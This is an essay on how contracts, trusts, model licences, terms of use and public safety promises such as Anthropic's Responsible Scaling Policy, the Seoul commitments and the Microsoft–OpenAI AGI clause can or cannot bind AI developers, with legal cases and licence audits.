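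If the trustee refuses consent to a release after reading the test results, a developer that goes ahead anyway breaks the licence and probably misuses the trustee's trade secret. The trustee can then ask a court for an order stopping the developer, instead of having to replace its board.

**Fine-tuning.** The developer has to change the weights to correct the fault. Customers may also want to fine-tune the model daily for their own work, and no trustee could review each change. The licence would have to allow routine changes in advance and require consent for riskier ones, such as removing a safeguard. It would also have to give the trust ownership of the altered weights. Otherwise the developer could alter a few weights and claim to have a different model.

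**Withdrawal.** The trustee could end the licence if the model proved dangerous, and the developer would have to switch it off. The developer might also need the trustee's consent to retire a model that small shops relied on, and the trustee could then require six months' notice. A trustee whose only purpose was safety would have no reason to require notice, so the trust document would have to mention users' interests too.

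### Where the arrangement fails

The developer needs the weights to run the model and would keep copies in several data centres. When the licence ended, the trustee could not easily check that the developer had deleted them all. A leak could end the weights' protection as a trade secret. When unofficial copies of Meta's Llama model appeared online in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices, but according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, it gave up as copies spread and people contested the notices. The trustee could encrypt the weights and keep the keys, but it would then be running part of the developer's computer system, and a mistake by the trustee could cut off every customer.

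Even if a trustee had perfect control of a model's weights, the developer would still have its data, code, chips and engineers. It could train a similar model from scratch and own the new weights. The same problem would arise without bad faith as the developer trained newer models, since a trust that held only last year's model would soon control very little. A trust cannot own a model that does not exist yet, so the developer would have to promise to transfer each new one when it was ready, and until then the trustee would have only that contractual promise.

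Lenders would be another obstacle. The UK Government factsheet notes that owners can use property as security for a loan, and that creditors can claim it when a business fails. A lender that already had security over the weights would normally keep its claim after the transfer. New lenders might charge more or refuse to lend, because the developer would have given away one of its most valuable assets. If the developer was already short of money when it gave the weights away, its creditors could ask a court to undo the transfer.

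Authors and publishers may have claims as well. If a model can reliably reproduce a novel, its weights might legally be a copy of it, although *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US statute does not settle the question. Copyright owners have the exclusive right both to copy their work and to authorise others to copy it, so a trustee that licensed such weights might itself be liable.

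Finally, the trustee would have to understand what it was approving. A company that usually manages family wealth could not judge whether the invoice fault was serious, and would probably rely on the developer's explanation. It could hire independent testers, at the developer's expense if the licence said so. But the ODI's pilots showed that trustees need to decide quickly, and a cautious trustee might take weeks to approve a repair that users needed that day.

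Most of the trustee's practical powers would come from the licence, and a developer could promise many of the same things in an ordinary contract without giving up its weights. Transferring the weights would matter most if someone hostile to the trust's purpose bought the developer. The buyer would get the staff and computers but would still need the trustee's consent to release the model.

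## Terms of use and model licences

Contracts already cover almost every use of a commercial AI model, but the customer makes most of the promises in them. Developers now use these contracts mainly to restrict what customers may do with a model and to limit what customers can claim if it fails. A developer could also promise its customers that it will test a model or hold back a dangerous one.

### From developer to deployer to user

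The bookkeeping company in the invoice example would accept the developer's business terms, build the model into its software and write separate terms for the shops. The shops would have no contract with the developer. A shopkeeper who also used the developer's own chatbot would have a contract with the developer for that use, on consumer terms.

*Loyal Agent Evals* points out that a deployer can promise its users more than the developer has promised it. For example, the bookkeeping company could promise that its software will never pay an invoice over $500 without a human's approval, and add its own check to enforce this. But if the check failed, the company would owe the shops for their losses and could probably recover very little from the developer.

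Developers also word their business terms to avoid duties of loyalty. In April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with business customers stated that the two sides "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". This wording makes it harder for a customer to argue that OpenAI acts on the customer's behalf and therefore owes the customer loyalty.

### What customers agree to

Large developers ban fairly similar uses. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, compared policies in force up to early 2025 in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. The policies commonly banned illegal activity, violence, harassment, impersonation, disinformation and harm to children. Several companies also banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it.

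These bans are meant to protect outsiders as well as the developer. But a person impersonated with a chatbot has no contract with anyone involved, so she normally cannot enforce the ban. The developer can enforce the ban, ignore a breach or rewrite the policy.

Other restrictions have little to do with safety. Anthropic's consumer terms of May 2024 barred customers from using its services to "develop any products or services that compete with our Services", including rival AI models. OpenAI and Google had similar terms. Meta banned people from using the output of Llama 2, a model it released for download, to improve other companies' language models. It dropped that ban for Llama 3.1 and instead required anyone who built a new model on Llama to start the new model's name with "Llama".

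Most of the remaining terms deal with what happens when something goes wrong. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 products, starting from a list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. They collected the documents between January and May 2025, and at least two research assistants read each product's terms.

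| What the terms do | Share of the 86 products |
|---|---|
| Exclude or limit warranties about the product | 97.7% |
| Allow changes without the other side's consent | 96.5% |
| Rule out whole types of damages, such as lost profits | 96.5% |
| Make the user cover certain claims against the provider | 87.2% |
| Exclude claims for negligence | 84.9% |
| Cap or fix the amount of damages | 83.7% |
| Exclude promises made outside the written terms | 67.4% |
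| Send disputes to arbitration, before a private judge | 54.7% |
| Ban class actions, in which many people sue together | 51.2% |

Only two of the 86 providers promised to cover a user's costs if the product's output infringed someone else's copyright.

The terms for Adobe's image generator, Firefly, limited damages to $100 or whatever the customer had paid in the previous three months, whichever was greater. Under a clause like that, a shop that pays $40 a month for the bookkeeping software could recover only $120 if the model approved $30,000 of forged invoices. The terms of 41 of the 86 products combined an arbitration clause with a ban on class actions. Such terms would bar 10,000 shops with the same problem from suing together, and few shopkeepers would go to arbitration alone over $120.

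Some of the findings were better for users. Arbitration clauses were less common than in an earlier survey of other online contracts, which found them in 66%. Most of the arbitration clauses still allowed small claims in court, and OpenAI gave new users 30 days to opt out. Large businesses can also negotiate their terms, but Newman and Sawicki left out products sold mainly under private agreements, so their figures describe the terms ordinary users get.

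American courts generally enforce caps and exclusions of this kind, though it is less settled whether a company can exclude whole types of damages in consumer terms. Even an unenforceable clause can discourage someone who believes it from suing. For that reason, Newman and Sawicki suggest voiding the worst terms and also penalising companies that use too many one-sided ones.

The terms also weaken tort law, which is supposed to make developers careful while there is little regulation. A developer that owes each injured customer $120 has less reason to delay a faulty model. But people who never accepted the terms keep whatever tort claims they have. If the invoice model paid a fraudster instead of a real supplier, the supplier could still sue for negligence, but would have to persuade a court that the developer owed it a duty of care.

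### Closing accounts

A developer rarely needs a court to enforce its use policy, because it can close the customer's account. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the maker of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for president. Suspension is quick and can harm a deployer more than a damages claim. If the developer cut off the bookkeeping company, every shop using the software would lose it the same day.

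A developer can enforce its terms only if it notices the misuse. Monitoring means looking at what customers type, some of which is confidential, and it is unclear how much monitoring developers do. Their models also don't always refuse requests that the terms prohibit. Henderson and Lemley report that models readily gave medical, legal and financial advice that the terms prohibited.

Developers can also use their terms against people who test models for faults. While researchers were studying whether image generators reproduced copyrighted pictures, the image company Midjourney warned in its terms that it would "come find" users whose infringement cost it money. Midjourney removed the threat after researchers complained.

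California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to build in a hidden marker that identifies AI-generated content, and to include a licence term obliging licensees to keep it. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the marker, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system. A legislature can therefore give a licence term legal force that a developer could not be sure of creating alone.

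### Licences for models that anyone can download

Suspending a user's account doesn't stop them from using a model once the developer has published its weights, because they can run it on their own computer. Developers who want to restrict such models rely on licences.

The best-known family, Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), lets people use and modify a model freely as long as they avoid a list of harmful uses. The 2022 licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, banned using the model to give medical advice. Meta's Llama licence is similar but lists the banned uses in a separate policy. Meta cited that policy in 2024 when a US government agency asked about the risks of open models.

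Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the licence, which creates a contract. The developer has to rely on copyright to enforce the licence against people who get a copy elsewhere. It allows copying only on certain conditions, so anyone who copies the model without meeting them infringes copyright, even if they never agreed to the licence. American courts have enforced open-source software licences on this basis. AI licences also commonly require anyone who passes the model on to include the original terms.

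Suppose a developer releases an image model under a licence that bans fake nude pictures of real people. A hobbyist accepts the licence, modifies the model and posts the new version on another site without the licence. A stranger downloads it and uses it to make such pictures. If copyright covers the model's weights, the developer can sue the stranger for infringement. If it doesn't, the stranger has made no promise and copied nothing that the law protects, so the developer can sue only the hobbyist.

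People have often used open image models in this way. As of their 2025 article, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over this or any other breach of its responsible-use terms. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that used open models to make such pictures, but did so as a public officer enforcing public law.

### Would a court enforce the terms?

Henderson and Lemley think the law explains the lack of lawsuits. They argue that copyright probably covers neither a model's weights nor its output. Most developers don't claim to own the output, and assign any rights in it to the user. Open-weight licences would then have little force against people who never agreed to them, and developers would have to sue for breach of contract instead of copyright infringement.

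To enforce its terms of use, a developer must first show that a contract exists. Courts generally accept a click on "I agree", but not terms merely posted on a website. If a notice near the sign-in button refers to the terms, courts decide case by case. Even a valid contract binds only the parties to it. If a customer posts a chatbot's answers online, a rival that never accepted the terms can collect those answers and train a model on them.

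The developer may then face pre-emption. Contract law in the United States is state law, while copyright law is federal, and the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York applied this rule against Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics. Google had displayed lyrics copied from Genius, in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it could not use a contract to control copying of them.

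A federal judge in California, William Alsup, went further in 2024. The social network X had sued Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts from the site, though X did not own those posts. Alsup wrote that X was trying to build "its own private copyright system", which would conflict with the one Congress had created. A developer that tries to stop rivals from training on output it doesn't own is in much the same position as X. Its position would look even worse if it had trained its own models on other people's websites without permission.

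The main counterargument comes from ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), in which another federal appeals court held that a contract is not equivalent to copyright because it affects only its parties. Many courts still follow that decision, so a developer's chances depend partly on where it sues.

Another reply applies only to safety terms. A ban on impersonating people, for example, concerns what someone does with a model's output, and the harm would be the same whether or not anything was copied. Henderson and Lemley accept that such terms are more likely to survive than bans on competition. Alsup himself said that copyright law should not displace state privacy laws, and that he was not dealing with contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties. On that reasoning, a developer's negotiated agreement with a large deployer is fairly safe, and so are many of the bans in a click-through use policy.

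These replies help developers that sell access to their models. They help much less with open-weight licences, because the person misusing the model has often not agreed to any terms.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as a software component protected by copyright. On that view, an app maker who ignores the model's licence risks an infringement claim. If Henderson and Lemley are right that models lack copyright protection, the app maker needed no permission. Only a test case would settle this, and developers have reasons to avoid bringing one. For example, a company defending its own collection of web pages in court would not want a ruling that terms of use can forbid such collection.

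Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, rather than companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. That seems right for models anyone can download, because the developer has little power to enforce the licence. It is less urgent for models that people use through an account, because the developer can close the account without first proving that its terms are legally enforceable.

### How often licences survive reuse

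Even an enforceable licence can do little if people remove it when they pass a model on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often this happens. They collected the licence information for 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software that used any of about 9,000 popular ones. They kept the 136,375 projects whose code loaded a model rather than only mentioning it, and compared each project's licence with the model's.

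In 35.5% of the cases in which an application used a model, the application had a permissive licence that dropped restrictions in the model's licence. AI licences with use restrictions were kept least often. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with such licences kept a licence of that type, compared with 6.7% for licences that ban commercial use.

The 0.4% does not mean that the other 99.6% broke the law or misused a model. A programmer may put a permissive licence on his own code and still respect the model's terms. Some projects don't distribute the model themselves but have the user's computer download it from Hugging Face, where the original licence may still appear. But someone who reads only the application's licence would usually not learn that the model's original licence bans some uses.

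The same research group's 2026 audit suggests that carelessness explains much of this. It examined permissive licences, which require little beyond including the licence text and copyright notice when passing on the work. The group traced 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model to an application, and checked the files in those chains where all three had permissive labels. Of the 4,077 models in these permissively labelled chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, even though their pages named the licence. Among applications using models that did have the proper documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice.

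The applications documented their own licences much better, and 74.2% had both the text and the notice. Programmers evidently know how to attach a licence but don't treat models as needing one. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in their 2025 audit. The tool would help people who want to comply, but it would not stop anyone who removed the restrictions on purpose. Neither audit measured how often people used models for banned purposes.

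### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A negotiated contract with a known customer avoids most of these problems. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. It later wanted assurances that the department would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the talks failed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

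The Pentagon's wording would have left Congress, the courts and the military's own lawyers to set the limits. Anthropic's wording would have added limits that might not be in the law. For example, if an agency could legally buy the phone location records of millions of Americans, the Pentagon's terms would allow it to use a model to search them for suspicious patterns, while Anthropic's might not.

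After rejecting Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger government systems. A private buyer that rejects a seller's terms usually just does not buy. The designation restricts the military's own use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon. The department relied on two separate legal provisions, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

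In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for that designation. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but one valid designation is enough to restrict the use of Claude in Pentagon work.

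On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

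Anthropic's freedom of contract had some effect, since it could refuse to sell on terms it rejected. But the Pentagon could make that refusal far more expensive than a private customer could. A bank that disliked Anthropic's terms could buy from a rival but could not restrict other companies' use of Claude. Anthropic could lose business with defence contractors as well as the $200 million contract. Other developers now know that they could face the same losses if they insist on similar terms.

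According to Press Rundown, the appeals court majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. A military has reason to worry about depending on a system that its supplier might change or restrict during an operation, so the government may treat a developer that keeps this control as a risk. But a developer that gives it up has only the customer's promise to follow the use policy, and would have to go to court to enforce it.

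That promise would have been hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had made it. Much of what the military does with a model is secret, so Anthropic might never have learned of a breach. People who sue the US government over a contract can normally get money but not an order forcing the government to perform it, and judges are reluctant to interfere in military decisions. A payment to Anthropic would not help the people under surveillance, who were not parties to the contract.

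Contract law gave Anthropic little help after the designation. In the Washington case, it argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority, not that the Pentagon had broken a promise. The Pentagon's supporters can reasonably object to a company setting limits on military action that elected officials have not chosen. Congress could write Anthropic's two limits into law, which would then apply whichever company supplied the model, whereas a contract with Anthropic would have left the Pentagon free to buy another developer's model for the same purposes.

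## Contracts and public promises that bind the developer

In the Pentagon dispute, a developer wanted promises from its customer. Developers also have to make promises, because they need other people's money, computers and labour. Courts routinely enforce promises in signed contracts, but developers have made their boldest safety promises on websites and at international summits, and it is much less clear that anyone could enforce those.

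### Buyers, insurers, evaluators and investors

A bank that spends $50 million a year on a model can negotiate terms that a small shop cannot. It might require the developer to share its test results, report serious faults within two days and keep the old model running until the bank has checked the new one. If the bookkeeping company in the invoice example had been that large, it could have insisted on hearing about the fault before the release. But a big customer bargains for itself, so the developer could give the bank a safer version and sell the faulty one to everyone else.

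A liability insurer has a wider interest, because it pays when the model injures strangers. It can charge more, or refuse cover, if a developer skips its tests. American steam boiler insurers did something similar in the nineteenth century by sending their own engineers to inspect the boilers they covered. The comparison is limited, because a developer worth a trillion dollars can pay most claims itself, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions.

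Outside evaluators who test models or review a developer's safety case depend on the developer for access, so their contracts determine what the public learns. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks, sets terms for reviewers of the company's risk reports. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see almost everything and may publish whatever they like except confidential information. These are good terms, but Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Even then, a reviewer who finds the risk unacceptable can only publish that opinion.

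Investors and cloud suppliers have more leverage than any of these, and so far they seem to have used it mostly for commercial ends. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. According to filings reviewed by GeekWire, Amazon owed $15 billion within weeks and must pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI files to list on the stock market or reaches an undisclosed milestone. The obligation to make the second payment lapses at the end of 2028, or earlier if a separate collaboration agreement between the two companies ends. Either company can ask a court to order the other to carry out the agreement, not just to pay damages.

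So the $35 billion gives OpenAI a reason to list its shares and keep a good relationship with Amazon. None of the terms GeekWire describes concerns safety, but the filings omit much, including the events that would release Amazon from paying.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained a term meant to protect OpenAI's mission. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI later built artificial general intelligence (AGI), Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it. As Not For Private Gain points out, this left OpenAI free not to sell AGI at all if that was best for humanity.

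To apply the clause, the companies needed a way to tell when OpenAI had achieved AGI. OpenAI's public definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", is too loose for a contract worth billions. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) quotes press reports that a 2023 agreement set a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. By that measure, a very profitable shopping assistant might count as AGI, but a model that could design weapons would not if it earned nothing.

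Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so too early. The nonprofit board could cut off its largest investor by making this declaration, which gave it real bargaining power but also an improper motive to declare AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract on the day OpenAI's restructuring closed. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the announcement doesn't explain. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

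Six months later the companies changed the terms again, as Microsoft (2026) announced.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap |
| Other companies' clouds | Closed to OpenAI's API (its service for software developers) until AGI | Open to all OpenAI products |

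Microsoft described the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reached the same conclusion. The April announcement doesn't mention the research methods, so part of the clause may still apply to them. Sam Altman had told an interviewer in February that OpenAI was no longer making deals "that stop when AGI gets reached".

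Both companies had sound commercial reasons for the change. OpenAI could sell through Amazon and others, and Microsoft no longer had to fear a surprise declaration of AGI. The change may also have removed a temptation to race, since neither company now stands to gain or lose a fortune when a panel declares AGI. But the clause also protected people outside the contract, and the two companies could delete it without asking them. California's right to advance notice from OpenAI's nonprofit covers changes of control and mission, but not the terms of a commercial licence.

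The 2025 agreement shows that contracts between AI companies can restrict development itself. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached, it had to keep its models below limits on computing power, though these were far above the size of any system then in use. The agreement also let OpenAI publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria". The companies wrote these terms to protect their business, and there is no technical reason an investor could not ask for similar ones to protect the public.

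### What employees may say

Employees often know about a dangerous fault long before customers or investors do, and their contracts affect whether they can tell anyone. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said this equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

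Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. The company dropped it and released most former employees from their promises. A court might not have enforced those promises, because letting someone keep what she already owns gives her little or nothing in return. But few people would risk most of their savings on that argument, so the clause could keep them quiet even if it was never tested in court.

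Anthropic now promises in its safety policy that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. It also promises to protect employees who report breaches of the policy. These promises may be the easiest part of the policy to enforce, because California courts sometimes treat an employer's written personnel policies as part of the employment contract.

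Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, has also given some protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with power to act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the invoice fault a tester might report would probably not qualify.

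In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the researchers believed OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In an open letter covered by Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three warned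 of a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A developer has good reasons to control what employees share outside the company, since a careless message could reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets. The law would not help the researchers much if the dispute really was about METR. Most American employees work without a fixed term, and an employer can dismiss them for any reason that is not unlawful. METR is a private organisation, so it is not among the recipients SB 53 lists. The researchers would have a better case if they had raised the same concerns with their managers or the attorney general and could show that this contributed to their dismissal.

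A contract could prevent some disputes like this one. When a developer hires an evaluator, the two could agree in writing which employees may answer the evaluator's questions and what those employees may show the evaluator. It would then be hard to argue that an employee who followed the agreement had mishandled information by answering.

### When a court will enforce a public promise

If a developer promises on its website to pause training when a model becomes too dangerous, and then doesn't pause, the obvious basis for a lawsuit is contract. But readers of a website give nothing in return for the promise. A customer might argue that the promise was part of what she paid for, but the terms of most AI products exclude promises made outside the written agreement.

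Courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return because someone reasonably relied on it. In Ricketts v. Scothorn, an 1898 Nebraska case, a grandfather promised his granddaughter $2,000 so that she would not have to work, and she gave up her job as a bookkeeper. He died before paying, and the court made his estate pay. An engineer who turned down a better salary elsewhere because a developer had promised to pause training might make a similar claim. She would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on a policy the company could revise. If she won, the court would most likely award her some of the lost salary rather than order the developer to pause.

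People outside a contract can enforce it if the parties meant to benefit them. The developer and the bookkeeping company could write into their contract that any shop using the software may sue over an undisclosed defect, and courts would readily enforce that term. Courts are much more reluctant to let outsiders sue when the supposed beneficiary is the whole public, even if one of the parties is a government. Outsiders also need a contract to enforce, and most safety promises are not part of one.

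The legal claim with the best prospects is that the promise misled somebody. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), California's Supreme Court let an activist use the state's consumer laws to challenge Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, since shoppers might buy shoes because of those statements. Nike later settled, and California's voters have since limited such private suits to people who lost money or property. The state's attorney general doesn't face that limit, and in his suit over the Hugging Face attack he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

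Investors have stronger rights. Federal securities law generally lets people who buy shares in a public offering recover their losses if the registration document contained an important false statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The statement has to be definite enough to be false. Google's 2004 prospectus included its motto "Don't Be Evil," which ABC News notes was not legally binding. Falsely stating "We tested this model for cyberattack skills before release" would be much riskier than printing such a motto.

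However, a broken promise counts as a false statement only if the company did not intend to keep it when making it, or kept claiming to comply after it had stopped. A developer that openly changes its policy before acting on the new version, even if only a day before, has probably misled nobody.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

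### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold, which is a very strong commitment if taken literally.

The commitments are weak as law. The governments hosting the summit gave the companies nothing in return and called the commitments voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. Nothing suggests that the sixteen companies meant to let each other sue, although one could argue that they exchanged promises, which is enough for a contract in principle. A company that did sue would have to prove that it had lost money because its rival was reckless.

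That leaves misleading statements. In an August 2025 document, Anthropic (2025) described how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. If a developer wrote that after abandoning the work, a regulator would have a definite statement to check against the facts. This makes regular public reports on voluntary promises useful, even though the promises themselves are not binding.

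### "Stop and assist"

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI's leaders were worried that a race late in AGI's development would leave nobody time for safety.

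A rival laboratory that reached that point and asked OpenAI to stop would have given nothing for the promise, and would have trouble showing that it had reasonably planned its business around OpenAI's help. OpenAI could reply that the rival was not value-aligned, or not close enough, and no outside panel exists to settle the question. Even if both companies were willing, an agreement between leading competitors to stop competing might bring in the antitrust authorities.

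The promise gained some legal weight in 2025, when the attorneys general required OpenAI's for-profit company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". But according to Not For Private Gain, the company would be legally bound to stop and assist only if the promise were in its certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI discarded the Charter, but they would find it far harder to prove that the conditions for stopping had been met.

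### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set safety levels for increasingly capable models and required protections to be ready at each level. If the protections fell behind, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. Many people understood this as a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and some Anthropic employees encouraged that interpretation. But the policy had always allowed the company to revise it.

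The changelog in the current version records the revisions. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but replaced detailed testing rules with general ones. It had found, for example, that a fixed rule to use 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities could become outdated. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

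Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If the careful ones stop while the careless ones continue, it says, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

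Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its own researchers or that accompany a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all the others with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

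Anthropic doesn't promise to pause if one rival is close behind and reckless, though it says it would still "strongly consider" it. That may well be the real situation, because several companies are releasing models of similar strength. This gap in the promise also matters now. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

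Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that such promises were not "worth the paper that they were never printed on". In the company's defence, a conditional promise it means to keep is more honest than an unconditional one it expects to break. But outsiders had valued the old promise because it seemed to apply even when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it when competition was making that situation more likely.

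Nobody had a good legal claim in February 2026. Customers had not paid for a pause, and most investors presumably didn't want one. Employees who had joined because of the promise knew, or could have read, that the board could change it. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes to the policy but doesn't need its consent, and it can publish a new version on the day that version takes effect. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by saying that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the policy requires both the board and the trust to approve its risk report. The board could remove that rule too, although the trustees could then replace most of the directors.

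Anthropic could have made the promise harder to withdraw by putting the pause in its charter, or by signing a contract under which a university would review its tests in return for the right to seek an injunction. Either step would have made the commitment less flexible. A contract written in 2023 might have required testing methods that Anthropic found inadequate a year later, and the university might have refused to renegotiate. A sensible contract would specify the duty to pause and let an independent expert choose the tests.

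Going public has probably given Anthropic's safety statements more legal force than any version of the policy did. If the prospectus describes its safeguards falsely, Anthropic could owe a great deal in damages. But those damages would compensate shareholders for the fall in the share price, and a prospectus that candidly warns of danger satisfies securities law without making anything safer. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to check whether the authority to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target. SB 53's penalties may not help much either, because Anthropic meets that law's requirements in separate documents.

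### Promises to give away extreme profits

Some proposals would settle in advance who benefits if a developer succeeds beyond anything in business history. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by a developer to give away a share of its profits if they become enormous. The profit thresholds are percentages of the world's economic output, so an ordinary successful company would owe nothing.

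Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a developer promises 1% of any annual profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output and 20% of any profit above that. The thresholds are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. If the developer's profit is $100 billion, it owes nothing. If its profit is $3 trillion, it owes 1% of $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) plus 20% of $1.8 trillion ($360 billion). The total is about $371 billion, or 12% of the profit.

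The idea depends on companies making the promise while such profits are a remote possibility. At that stage it costs shareholders very little in expectation and may win the company goodwill with staff and governments, so directors could defend signing it as a business judgment. Once the profits arrive, shareholders have strong reason to fight it.

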